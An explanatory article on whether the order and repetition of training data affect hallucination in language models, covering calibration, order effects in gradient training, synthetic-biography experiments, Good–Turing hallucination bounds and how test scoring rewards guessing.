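# How the order and repetition of training data affect hallucination in language models

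## What does it mean to say that data order causes hallucination?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing, which also supplies most of what it can write about the world, such as birthdays, capitals and who works where. Sometimes it writes something false with the same assurance as something true, which researchers call hallucination. Two suspected causes are how often a fact appears during training and when it appears. To say that data order causes hallucination is to claim that the same model, trained on the same material in a different sequence, would have given more or fewer confident false answers. Many experiments that bear on this claim test something slightly different, so the terms need to be used carefully.

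### How a model learns from a sequence of examples

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given "Paris is the capital of", a model assigns a probability to every token that could follow. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows in the text. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the right token received: about 0.69 if the model gave "France" one chance in two, about 4.6 if it gave one chance in a hundred. The training program then works out a gradient, which shows how a small change in each of the model's weights (the adjustable numbers that hold everything it has learned) would alter the loss. Finally it moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

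new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

A gradient update usually draws on a batch of many examples, and the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, commonly shrinks as training goes on. The model retains the examples only as changes to its weights, and each new gradient depends on the weights that earlier updates produced. Swapping two batches may therefore change the update that each one produces.

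Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as questions with good answers. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully open family of models that were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. They then had 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" weighted towards code, mathematics and question answering. After that, they were trained on 50 or 100 billion tokens to accustom them to long documents, and then trained to be assistants.

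An epoch is one full pass through a dataset. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (Elgaar and Amiri, 2026) notes that pretraining typically lasts a single epoch, because rereading old text is inefficient while new text is abundant. Fine-tuning on a small dataset often takes several epochs. Within an epoch, the examples usually appear in random order, which is called shuffled training. A model can still see the same fact many times in one epoch. Each appearance of a fact in the training data, in any wording, is an exposure. Einstein's birthday gets many exposures in one epoch, while a little-known person's may get just one, in an obituary.

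### What counts as a hallucination

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

The missing doubt is as much a fault here as the wrong date. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue for a strict definition along these lines, in which a hallucination is a false answer that a model gives with confidence, and a reply of "I don't know" does not count. They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five large conferences and found that only 35% define the word this way. They also surveyed 24 first authors, of whom 23 thought that researchers should keep hallucination separate from expressed uncertainty and four had done so in their own work.

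Much of the research on data order reports only accuracy or loss, and a change in either doesn't necessarily mean a change in hallucination. For example, two models could each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, but the first makes up answers to the remaining 40 while the second responds "I don't know." Their hallucination rates would be 40% and zero, despite their equal accuracy.

Wider definitions are common. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, include faulty arithmetic in their survey, and Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, propose to cover every case in which a model's inaccurate picture of some reference "world" becomes visible to the user. These definitions are too broad for a question about data order. When Kalai and colleagues asked the same open model in ten trials how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it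 answered "2" or "3". They trace this reasoning error partly to the model receiving chunks such as "EEP" instead of single letters. A related model that spells the word out step by step gets the answer right. Reordering the facts in the training data is therefore unlikely to fix such an error.

Outdated answers are a harder case, since a model can confidently give an answer that was true last year but is false today. Kim and colleagues count a lack of current information among the causes of hallucination. Outdated answers are still worth treating separately here because order affects them differently. When a fact has changed, the later statement is right because it is later, so training on data in chronological order might help, whereas it would not stop a model from inventing a birthday. Newer training also does not simply overwrite the old. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and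 Gulcehre (2026) taught models invented facts and then trained them on changed versions. The models gave the new answer to an open question, but they also kept confirming the old answer when asked whether it was correct.

Kim and colleagues test whether a model that hallucinates can still produce the right answer. They ask the same question in 30 paraphrases, with varied instructions and settings. If any version produces the right answer, the fact is still accessible. Otherwise, it is either missing or inaccessible. A drop in accuracy after further training could reflect either result, but the model may have lost the fact only if every version fails.

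### Confidence and calibration

Confidence can refer to wording, as in Kim and colleagues' definition, or to the probability that a model assigns to an answer. Calibration is how closely the probabilities a model assigns to its answers match how often those answers are right. If a model assigns a probability of 80% to each of a hundred answers and 80 are right, it is calibrated at that level. If only 50 are right, it is overconfident.

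A calibrated model can still be wrong nearly all the time. For example, a model with no information about a person's birthday might give each of 365 days a probability of 1/365. This is perfectly calibrated, but if the model must name a day, it will be wrong 364 times in 365. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining pushes models towards calibration and that later training can pull them away from it, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. They also derive a result about frequency, a minimum error rate based on singleton facts, which appear exactly once in the training data.

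Researchers can measure misplaced confidence from a model's probabilities, without asking it questions. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's loss on people who never appeared in training with the loss of an ideal guesser that has learned only how common each answer is. Suppose there are 300 equally common birthplaces. The ideal guesser gives each a probability of 1/300 and has a loss of about 5.7. A model that puts 90% on one town for no good reason, and spreads the rest evenly, has an average loss of about 8.0. The excess loss is a measure of overconfidence. It can differ from how confident the model's sentences sound, since fine-tuning can teach a model to hedge or bluff, but it is the better measure for a small model that has never learned to write "I don't know".

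### Four things that "order" can mean

Data order, in its simplest sense, is the sequence in which a model is trained on a fixed set of examples. Elgaar and Amiri cut a large text collection into samples of 2,048 tokens, then trained some models on the samples in random order and others on the same samples sorted by a property such as how common their words are.

People also use "order" to mean the number and spacing of exposures. Strictly, the number is frequency and only the spacing is order, but the two can leave similar traces in a model. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned a small model on six similar datasets in turn and found that its activations for the datasets fell along a line, sorted by how recently each had appeared. Training on an old dataset again moved it to the most recent end of the line, and training on a dataset for fifteen epochs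 instead of five moved it in the same direction.

Data order also includes the order of whole training stages, such as general English before code and mathematics. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026), models of up to a billion weights that began with other material, such as code, ended with a higher loss on English than models that began with English.

Data order can also mean the order of statements inside one text. Most language models predict each word using only the words before it, so it matters whether a name comes before or after a birthday. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, shuffled the sentences within short biographies, which can be done without changing when each biography appears in training.

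A curriculum is a deliberate plan for what data a model sees at each point in training. It may involve any of these, and often several at once.

### The test of a pure order effect

Researchers can isolate the effect of order by training a model twice from the same starting weights and changing only the sequence of examples. Both runs use the same examples, shown the same number of times, with the same number of updates and the same learning-rate schedule. Any difference between the resulting models, beyond the ordinary variation between runs, is the effect of order.

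Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A helps B while B hurts A*, ran this test in fine-tuning. They trained a small open model on two blocks of examples from neuroscience papers, one of definitions and one of critiques of research methods, and then tested it on questions that require combining two pieces of evidence. Accuracy was 9.55 percentage points higher with the definitions last than with them first. The gap grew to 15.12 points under a constant learning rate, which makes sense because a falling rate gives the last block smaller updates and so reduces its advantage.

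That is a large effect from order alone, but it was not general. Order had a clear effect in two of the five pairs of example types in the main test, and in one of those the effect was the opposite of the one predicted. With three runs per order, effects below about two points would have been hard to detect. The experiment measured accuracy by similarity to a reference answer, so it does not show whether the wrong answers became more or less confident.

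Any two shuffles of the training data give slightly different models, so the effect of a particular order has to be compared with this ordinary variation. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), five runs of a 300-million-weight model that differed only in their shuffle had a standard deviation in loss of about 0.007, roughly the same as five runs that differed only in their random starting weights. *PolyPythias* (2025), a collection of 45 further pretraining runs that varied both, found the course of training highly consistent apart from a few outliers. One random order therefore seems about as good as another on average, but two models with the same loss can still be wrong about different people. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes runs that could be used for a finer comparison. The Allen Institute for AI has released these separately seeded runs of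 one 50-billion-token training stage, which use the same data in different orders.

Even a clean test can show that data order has an effect without showing why. When Elgaar and Amiri sorted their samples by word frequency, programming sites moved to the start of training, medical abstracts to the middle and general web pages towards the end. The samples were the same, so any difference is an effect of order, but it could come from the difficulty of the words or from the subject matter.

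### Why studies change frequency and order together

Most practical schemes would fail the test, usually because an engineer who wants a better model has no reason to hold frequency fixed. *Beyond Random Sampling* (Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) includes both kinds of experiment. One sorted a fixed set of 10 billion tokens from easy to hard, which changes only the order. Another drew 10 billion tokens from a larger pool according to a schedule. Under one of the paper's formulas, about a quarter of the tokens come from the hardest of ten groups and less than 1% from the easiest, whereas random sampling would take about a tenth from each. If a model trained this way does better, the improvement may come from the order or from the selection.

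Zucchet and colleagues changed order and repetition together in a different way. They trained a model on a subset of people first and then on everyone, and it ended up with more knowledge. The people in the subset received extra exposures early in training. Ordinary training recipes also combine order and repetition. The data mixes for Olmo 3 may repeat material, so a fact in the midtraining mix can gain both extra exposures and a late position. Fine-tuning on new facts is similar, because the old facts usually stop appearing when the new ones begin. Measuring how much of the damage comes from order would require a comparison with training on the old and new facts shuffled together.

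### Why researchers invent people

Exposures to real facts are very hard to hold fixed because nobody can count them. Davidson and colleagues note that even when developers release the training data, there is so much of it that exposure to any given fact is nearly impossible to estimate. A birthday may appear in a paraphrase, a translation or a quiz. Allen-Zhu and Li also worry that when a model answers a question about Abraham Lincoln, that exact question may have been in its training data.

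Their remedy was to write synthetic biographies of 100,000 people who don't exist. One is Anya Briar Forger, born on October 2, 1996, who grew up in Princeton, studied communications at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and worked for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park. After training, the experimenters ask the model, "What is the birth date of Anya Briar Forger?" A program picked the date at random from 67,200 possibilities, so a model that answers correctly has almost certainly learned it from her biography. *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model* (2026) uses the same method with 2,000 fictional people.

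The experimenter decides how many biographies each person gets, in what wording and at what point in training. To guard against leaks, *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) discarded every invented name that already occurred in the model's original training text, and Zucchet and colleagues tested each person with sentence patterns that the model had not seen for that person. The experimenter can also easily leave some people out of training entirely, so that any confident birth date the model gives for one of them must be a hallucination. Zucchet and colleagues found that this overconfidence appears just as the model begins to learn about the people it has seen.

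Zucchet and colleagues' setup is less realistic than ordinary training. By default, their model had 44 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, and the facts it learned were unrelated to one another. Real facts are often related, as when a person's birthplace is a clue to their language or their employer is a clue to their city. The researchers cite earlier work in which small models trained on such biographies store and use knowledge much as large ones do. This gives some reassurance that the mechanism is the same in larger models, but less that any effect is the same size.

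The method allows a simple test of order alone. A researcher writes ten biographies for each invented person and trains two models on the same set. In the first run, Anya's ten biographies appear near the beginning of training. In the second, they swap places with the ten biographies of someone who appeared near the end. The researcher then asks both models for Anya's date of birth and counts confident wrong dates separately from answers that express uncertainty.

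## Can order matter when the model sees the same examples?

Order can matter because each update starts from the weights the previous update produced. For two examples, a few lines of calculus give the size of the effect. It is harder to say how much of the effect remains after training on billions of examples, and most of the disagreement is about this.

### Why two updates do not commute

Two operations commute if they give the same result in either order, as adding 3 and adding 5 do. Suppose training starts from model weights θ and takes one step on example A and one on example B, with learning rate η. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the loss on each example at θ. If these gradients stayed fixed, the two steps would commute, since the weights would change by −ηg_A − ηg_B in either order.

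They don't stay fixed. A matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian and written H, describes how a gradient changes as the weights move. A small move d changes the gradient by about Hd. The step on A moves the weights by −ηg_A, so when training reaches B, the gradient there is about

g_B − ηH_B g_A

where H_B is the Hessian of the loss on B. After the step on B, the weights are

θ_AB ≈ θ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_B g_A

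Going from B to A instead gives the same expression, except that the last term is η²H_A g_B. Subtracting one from the other leaves

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, proves this for losses whose curvature changes smoothly, with an error that shrinks as the cube of the learning rate. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives the same explanation in words: the two training paths end in different places because the curvature along them differs.

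A model with a single weight, θ, is enough to show the effect. Example A has loss ½θ², which pulls the weight towards 0, and example B has loss ½(θ − 1)², which pulls it towards 1. The gradients are θ and θ − 1, and both second derivatives are 1. The weight starts at 0.5, halfway between the two targets, and the learning rate is 0.5.

| Order | Start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
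| A, then B | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625 |
| B, then A | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 |

Training ends nearer to the target of whichever example came last. The gap between the two orders is 0.25, which matches the formula's 0.5² × (0.5 − (−0.5)). With a learning rate of 0.05, the gap would be 0.0025, so cutting the learning rate to a tenth cuts the effect of order to a hundredth.

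Under the formula, order would make no difference if A and B depended on entirely separate weights, because a step on one wouldn't change the other's gradient, and H_B g_A and H_A g_B would both be zero. Facts in a language model share weights, so order probably has some effect, but its size depends on how much the facts interfere with each other.

Sweeney used the formula to predict which of two datasets should come first to get a low loss on a third. The prediction depends on the sign of the difference in weights multiplied by the third dataset's gradient. In instruction fine-tuning, with only a small part of the final layer trainable, the prediction was correct 98.1% of the time when each dataset got one step. The formula was less reliable for longer training, with accuracy falling to 73.1% at twenty steps each, compared with 50% for guessing.

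### Optimizers with memory

The derivation assumes that each update uses only the current gradient. Developers usually train language models with an optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into updates) such as AdamW, which also keeps running averages of past gradients. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that these averages make order matter in a second way, which doesn't depend on curvature.

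Momentum, a simpler method, shows how this works. Each update follows a running average made of, say, 90% of the old average and 10% of the new gradient. After 16 steps, the first step's gradient has had about 81% of its full effect, while the last step's gradient has had only 10%. Swapping two examples therefore changes the weights at that point even if their gradients stay the same. This effect is proportional to η, so at small learning rates it is larger than the η² term. Sweeney measured how the effect of order varied with the learning rate in a one-billion-weight model and found an exponent of 0.998 with momentum and 1.988 without it. *Commutator Memory* (2026) reports exponents of about 0.91 for AdamW on two models of that size, and finds that the plain formula's predictions are at most weakly informative there.

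Some of this depends on when the measurement stops, because a gradient still in the running average will have the rest of its effect in later steps. The differences in loss are also small. Sweeney fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, on two mixtures of mathematics and code, with 25 shuffles of each. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the average losses of the two mixtures differed by 0.00083, while reshuffling alone produced a standard deviation of 0.00168. A comparison based on one shuffle of each would have ranked the mixtures incorrectly about a third of the time. That matters to a researcher choosing between two similar mixtures, but a change of a few thousandths in loss gives little reason to expect many more false answers.

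### Why random order mostly cancels

Small effects could still add up over a long run. After a step on A, the gradient on B contains the extra term −ηH_B g_A, which depends on what came before B. LeDoux (2026) argues in *The Order Is The Message* that shuffling makes these extra terms point in unrelated directions, so they largely cancel. Their sum then grows with the square root of the number of steps. If the order makes them point the same way, the sum grows in proportion to the number of steps. Over 10,000 steps of equal size, the sum would be about 100 units with shuffling and 10,000 with the terms aligned. Training orders that keep similar material together for long stretches, such as chronological or easy-to-hard pretraining, might therefore have effects that shuffling would cancel.

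LeDoux tested the idea by training a small network to add two numbers and wrap the result round at 9,973, as hours on a clock wrap round at 12. The network trained on 300,000 of the roughly 100 million possible pairs. Every run started with the same weights and went through the same pairs once per epoch.

- With one random order, repeated in every epoch, the network reached 99.5% accuracy on unseen pairs by epoch 659.
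- With a regular order that stepped through the numbers in strides, also repeated, it reached 99.5% by epoch 487.
- With a new shuffle in every epoch, it memorised the training pairs but got only 0.30% of unseen pairs right after 5,000 epochs.
- With the pairs sorted by their answers, it did not learn even the training pairs.

This shows that order alone can determine whether a network learns a rule, but it is weak evidence about language models. LeDoux ran the reshuffled version with only one random seed. In an easier version, with a smaller modulus and 26.5% of the pairs available for training, reshuffling also worked, and training with repeated orders was only about 20% faster. The successful runs also repeated one sequence hundreds of times, whereas pretraining typically goes through its data once. Finally, most birthdays have to be learned one at a time because they don't follow a rule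 as clock arithmetic does.

### A trace of order inside a language model

Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that order had a lasting effect when they fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.2-1B on six similar datasets in turn. The datasets contained questions and answers about 16,000 famous people, such as when each was born. The researchers replaced every name with a made-up alias to stop the model from drawing on what it had learned in pretraining.

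They then trained linear probes to tell whether an alias came from the first dataset or the last. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a question. The probes were right about 90% of the time on aliases left out of their training. The researchers next trained the model for 30 more epochs on all six datasets mixed together, which did not require it to distinguish between them. New probes were still right about 63% of the time, where chance is 50%.

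Several checks suggest that the probes were detecting training order. Their accuracy fell to chance when the datasets had been mixed from the start, and also on a model with no fine-tuning. Differences in loss or in the model's confidence did not fully explain the result. The probes did equally well without repetition, when each stage lasted one epoch with five times as many different examples. The model could also learn to name, with about 80% accuracy, the stage in which an unfamiliar alias had appeared.

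These results show that training order leaves a trace in the model, but not that it affects hallucination. The probes detected when an alias had appeared in training, but the experiment did not test whether the model gave more false answers about early aliases than about late ones. A model could carry such a trace and still answer questions about both groups equally well.

### Evidence from shuffled pretraining

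The best-known result for pretraining comes from *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a family of open models with a public record of the order in which they saw their data. Its developers concluded that training order has little impact on memorisation. They gave a 12-billion-weight model the first 32 tokens of every training sequence and checked whether it produced the next 32 exactly. The sequences that passed were spread evenly through training, not concentrated near the end as the developers had expected. The number in each batch closely followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern expected when events occur at random at a constant rate.

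Results like this support a broader argument against large effects of order. If a model can recite a passage after training on hundreds of billions of words of other text, training on unrelated material does not necessarily erase earlier learning. Order should then matter mainly when examples contradict each other. If one text links A to B and a later one links A to C, the model may predict C instead of B. A later text that links C to D does not affect the link from A to B. On this view, catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning during later training, is mainly a risk for small models or for data in a very uneven order.

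The argument is plausible, but the memorisation test is coarse. A sequence counts as memorised only if all 32 tokens are right, so a model could become somewhat less sure of many early facts without changing the count. Passages that are easy to guess, or that appear several times in the data, could also count as memorised regardless of their place in the training order. Memorised sequences were also spread evenly across the training order for a model trained on deduplicated data, but removing near-identical documents still leaves shorter passages that recur.

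A finer measurement does show that models give slightly higher probabilities to texts they saw later in training. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, compared the probability that Pythia and OLMo models give to their training texts with each text's position in training. The correlation was only between 0.001 and 0.1, but it was statistically clear with up to a million short sequences. It nearly vanished when they scored the same texts with a model that had trained on almost the same data in a different order. In one OLMo model, the order of the first epoch was still detectable after another 2.3 trillion tokens of training. Position in shuffled pretraining therefore has a lasting effect, but a tiny one for a typical text.

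Order can matter more when early material isn't repeated later. For *Hubble*, a set of models built to study memorisation, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted biographies, book passages and test questions at different phases of pretraining in six one-billion-weight models. The models remembered text less well if it appeared only early in training, and could forget it without further exposures. This needn't conflict with the Pythia result, because shuffling tends to spread the copies of a repeated passage across the whole run, whereas the *Hubble* experiment confined them to one phase.

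### When order would stop mattering

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Free-Recipe Limit*, ask what would have to be true for order to have no effect at all. They imagine a student with two textbooks and make three assumptions:

- **Patience:** the student can reread until nothing changes.
- **Coherence:** the books never disagree.
- **Room:** the student never has to forget one thing to remember another.

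Under these assumptions, the student ends up with the same knowledge whichever book comes first.

The mathematical version covers a linear model trained by plain gradient descent. Each book's examples affect the weights only along certain directions. Let P_A and P_B be the matrices that pick out the directions covered by books A and B, let I be the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and let δ be the starting distance from weights that would answer everything correctly. Training on A until nothing changes removes all the error in A's directions and leaves (I − P_A)δ. Training on B then leaves (I − P_B)(I − P_A)δ. Subtracting the result for the opposite order gives

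(P_B P_A − P_A P_B)δ

The difference between the two orders is zero if the two sets of directions are at right angles, or if one contains the other. Otherwise, it is at most half the length of δ. As the books cover more of what the student needs, the remaining error approaches zero in both orders, and so does the difference.

Coherence is essential here, as the one-weight example shows. Its two training examples disagree about the target, so training longer on each one makes order matter more. Training on A until the weight stops changing and then doing the same with B ends at 1, while the reverse order ends at 0, so the gap grows from 0.25 to 1. If both examples had pulled the weight towards 0, either order would have ended at 0.

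Real networks meet these conditions only roughly. The linear account holds in the lazy regime, where training barely changes a network's internal features. Chen and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning falls outside this regime, so they used the theory to predict the direction of effects and measured their sizes in 761 fine-tuning runs on competition mathematics, with models of 0.5 to 14 billion weights.

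The main comparison of orders used six pairs of topics, with equal amounts of data for each topic. The largest difference between the two orders was 6.2 percentage points, in accuracy summed over algebra and combinatorics. Two repeats of this experiment gave differences of 1.0 point in the opposite direction and 1.5 points in the original direction. The result also depended heavily on when training stopped. Within a single run for this pair, one order went from 11.2 points ahead to 11.6 points behind. A study that measures accuracy only at the end of training could therefore find either order better.

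Shuffling two topics together had a more consistent effect, raising summed accuracy in all six pairs, by 4.8 points, compared with training on one topic after the other. About three quarters of that gain came from the topic that would otherwise have come first, which suggests ordinary forgetting of that topic during training on the second. Order can therefore matter even when the topics don't contradict each other.

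When training examples conflict, their order can affect which version the model follows. Chen and colleagues split one set of problems in half and wrote the answers as numerals in one half and as words in the other. The model solved almost the same number of problems whether they shuffled the halves together or trained on one after the other. But training on one after the other raised the share of correct answers written in the later style by about 27 percentage points. In a version with a stronger conflict, they added 1 to every answer in one half. Among responses that gave either the original answer or that answer plus 1, 87% matched the later version after training on the halves in turn, compared with 41% after shuffling. When the researchers specified the style in each numeral-or-word problem, order no longer affected the style of the answers.

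AdamW's average of recent gradients does not seem to explain this. The average covers roughly the last ten steps, so alternating the two versions in longer blocks should have produced the effect. But blocks of up to 27 steps gave about the same results as shuffling, and the balance began to shift only when each block held a complete pass through one version.

The nearest factual equivalent is a collection of text that gives two birth dates for the same person. If facts behave like these maths answers, a model that sees all the texts with one date before any with the other will tend to repeat the date it saw second, whether or not it is correct. Chen and colleagues scored answers only by whether they matched, so their experiments do not show how confident the model would be in a wrong date.

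## How much hallucination should be expected whatever the order?

If a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training data, a model can't learn it from that data in any order. Statisticians can estimate how much a dataset leaves out by counting the facts that appear in it exactly once. Since 2023, theorists have used that estimate to derive a minimum rate of hallucination. This minimum depends on counts, not order, so it is a baseline for judging how much difference order could make.

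### Estimating what the data leaves out

The Good–Turing estimate goes back to Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a researcher draws 100 mentions of facts at random from a source, and 20 of them are of singleton facts, which appear only once in the sample. The estimated chance that the next mention is of a fact not yet seen is then about 20%.

To see why, we can set aside each of the 100 mentions in turn and check whether the other 99 include the same fact. They don't for the 20 singletons, so 20 of the 100 mentions would be new to someone who had seen only the other 99.

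The estimate divides the number of singletons (facts mentioned once) by the total number of mentions, not by the number of different facts. If 20 of 100 mentions are singletons and the other 80 cover 20 facts, half of the 40 different facts are singletons, but the estimate is still 20%.

The estimate is rough with 100 mentions but improves quickly as the number grows. Kalai and colleagues use a guarantee from earlier work that holds for any distribution of facts. Under this guarantee, an estimate from a million mentions has a 95% probability of being within about half a percentage point of the truth.

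### From unseen facts to false statements

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses the estimate to derive a minimum hallucination rate for a model that writes statements without a prompt. The paper considers arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. One of its examples is what a certain person had for lunch last Tuesday, and where. The fact that 17 is less than 252,395 is not arbitrary, because a model could learn the rule for comparing numbers.

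Their simplest bound has these conditions:

- The training documents are random samples from a fixed source, with no errors and at most one fact each.
- False statements greatly outnumber true ones.
- Nothing in the training data makes one unseen statement more likely to be true than another.

Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements ÷ false statements) − 7/√n

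where n is the number of training documents. Suppose that there are a million documents, the singleton rate is 20%, miscalibration is 2%, and there are 100,000 false statements for each true one. The bound is 20 − 2 − 0.3 − 0.7, so at least 17% of what the model writes will be false.

Miscalibration here is measured over whole statements, regardless of wording. The calculation groups statements to which the model gives similar probabilities, then replaces each statement's true probability with its group's average. Miscalibration is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn the model's distribution into this averaged one. It is zero for a model that matches the source exactly, but also for one that gives every possible statement the same probability.

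The proof has three main steps:

1. By the Good–Turing estimate, the source puts about 20% of its probability on true statements that are missing from the training data.
2. A calibrated model matches the source's probabilities group by group, so it must put about 20% of its own probability on unseen statements. A miscalibrated model can put less there, which is why the bound subtracts miscalibration.
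3. The model cannot tell which unseen statements are true. Since nearly all of them are false, nearly all of the 20% falls on false ones.

The two small corrections cover lucky guesses, groups that mix seen and unseen statements, and error in the Good–Turing estimate.

No one could prove a much higher minimum under these conditions. Kalai and Vempala describe a program that memorises its training facts and usually repeats one of them. With a probability equal to the singleton rate, it instead picks an unseen statement at random. The program is nearly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is no higher than the singleton rate.

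The bound matters in practice because lowering the pretraining loss pushes models towards calibration. Suppose a model puts 30% of its probability on the statements it rates most likely, and those statements make up 40% of the source. Multiplying all their probabilities by a factor slightly above one would lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of the loss under this change equals the gap between the two shares, here 10 percentage points. If training reaches a point where no such adjustment helps, the gap must be zero.

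### From giving answers to judging them

The 2023 bound is of little use for birthdays because its first correction is so large. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the correction is at least 300/364, or 82 percentage points. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues proved a theorem that works for birthdays and also covers questions and "I don't know" answers.

They begin with an easier task, judging whether a proposed answer is valid. Half of the proposed answers are valid ones from the training distribution and half are random errors. Any language model can do this task if one accepts the answers to which it gives a probability above a threshold, which for birthdays is 1/364. The paper proves that

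error rate in answering ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

where the ratio uses the question with the most valid answers and the one with the fewest wrong answers. The last term, δ, is a weak form of miscalibration. It is the difference between the model and the training distribution in the total probability of answers above the threshold.

The model that knows nothing about a person's birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold, so it rejects every date. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, but that date makes up half of the test, so its error rate in judging dates is 50%. Doubling this gives 100%, which is close to the model's error rate when it has to name a date.

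No training method can do better on average with arbitrary facts. The right answer to an unseen question has no connection with anything in the data, so one can imagine that chance picks it after training has finished. Any way of accepting and rejecting answers then has an expected error rate of 50% on that question. Adding up over all unseen questions, and using the singleton rate to estimate how common they are, gives the theorem. With a probability of at least 99%,

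hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/(wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples. The singleton rate is now the number of questions that the data answers exactly once, divided by N. For birthdays with a singleton rate of 20%, a billion examples and no miscalibration, the minimum is about 19%. With a million examples it is only about 8%, because the third term is then almost 12 percentage points.

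The theorem gives no minimum for country capitals, which appear many times in any large collection of text. It also assumes that people ask about each subject in proportion to how often it appears in the training data. Users should expect a higher rate if they ask mostly about obscure people and a lower rate if they ask mostly about celebrities.

### Why tests reward guessing

These minimums apply only to calibrated models, so they don't make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a database and a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know". It would be badly calibrated, because expressions of doubt would be far more common in its output than in its training text. Developers try to move models in this direction after pretraining, but with limited success, which Kalai and colleagues blame partly on the usual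 tests.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model scores best by guessing, however unsure it is. A random guess at someone's birthday, for example, earns 1/365 of a point on average. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know".

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that each question should state a penalty for errors. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. With a penalty of nine points, for example, a model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure.

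Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the effect of scoring by giving 4,326 factual questions to four leading models of the time. They used a simple remedy for hallucination in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the remedy cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but it also cut right answers from 71% to 61%. Ranking by accuracy would therefore place the more reliable version lower. When the questions stated the penalty for errors, a version of the remedy adapted to the scoring did better for all four models at every penalty, including zero.

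The experiment shows that accuracy scores can make a method that reduces hallucination look worse. It doesn't show how much of the hallucination in released models comes from developers paying attention to these scores.

### What is left for order to change

Reordering the training data leaves the singleton rate unchanged. The 2025 theorem also holds for any algorithm that takes N examples and produces a model, including one that sorts the examples from easy to hard before training. So a curriculum that only rearranges the data cannot get below the minimum.

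The same reasoning applies to an algorithm that copies some of its examples ten times before training. The copies add no information about unseen people, so the relevant singleton rate is the one before copying. When experiments reduce hallucination by repeating chosen facts, the improvement must come from something other than a lower singleton rate, such as a change in calibration.

But a minimum is not a prediction. Two orders could share a minimum of 19% while one model hallucinated on 20% of questions and the other on 40%. For arbitrary facts, order could make this difference in three ways:

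- **Calibration:** one order might leave the model readier than another to state things it has never seen.
- **Abstention:** one order might teach the model to say "I don't know" more often.
- **Retention:** one order might cause the model to lose facts that were in its data.

The first two overlap mathematically. A model that outputs "I don't know" for unseen questions at a higher rate than in the training data is miscalibrated by definition, and δ grows accordingly. The distinction is still useful in practice because developers can directly train models to abstain.

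Forgetting facts, by contrast, can raise the hallucination rate without making the model miscalibrated. Suppose the singleton rate is 20%, and the model also forgets facts that account for another 10% of questions. If it spreads its probability evenly over all dates for both groups of people, it remains calibrated but hallucinates on about 30% of questions. The bound still holds, but it doesn't account for the extra 10 points.

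Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, give another way to check this reasoning, using a model's innovation rate, which is the probability it gives to statements absent from its training data. Under conditions like Kalai and Vempala's, if at most one unseen statement in 10,000 is true, on average at least 99.99% of that probability falls on false statements. Order would therefore have to change the innovation rate to change hallucination noticeably. Das and Srivastava treat the training data as an unordered collection, but their argument applies to the model that each order produces.

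The experiment supports this only in a very simple setting. It used models trained on 2,350 customer reviews to predict each word from the previous one to six words. The share of a model's sentences that were new closely tracked the share that people or other models classified as not being reviews. A sentence that isn't a review is a very different error from a false claim about the world.

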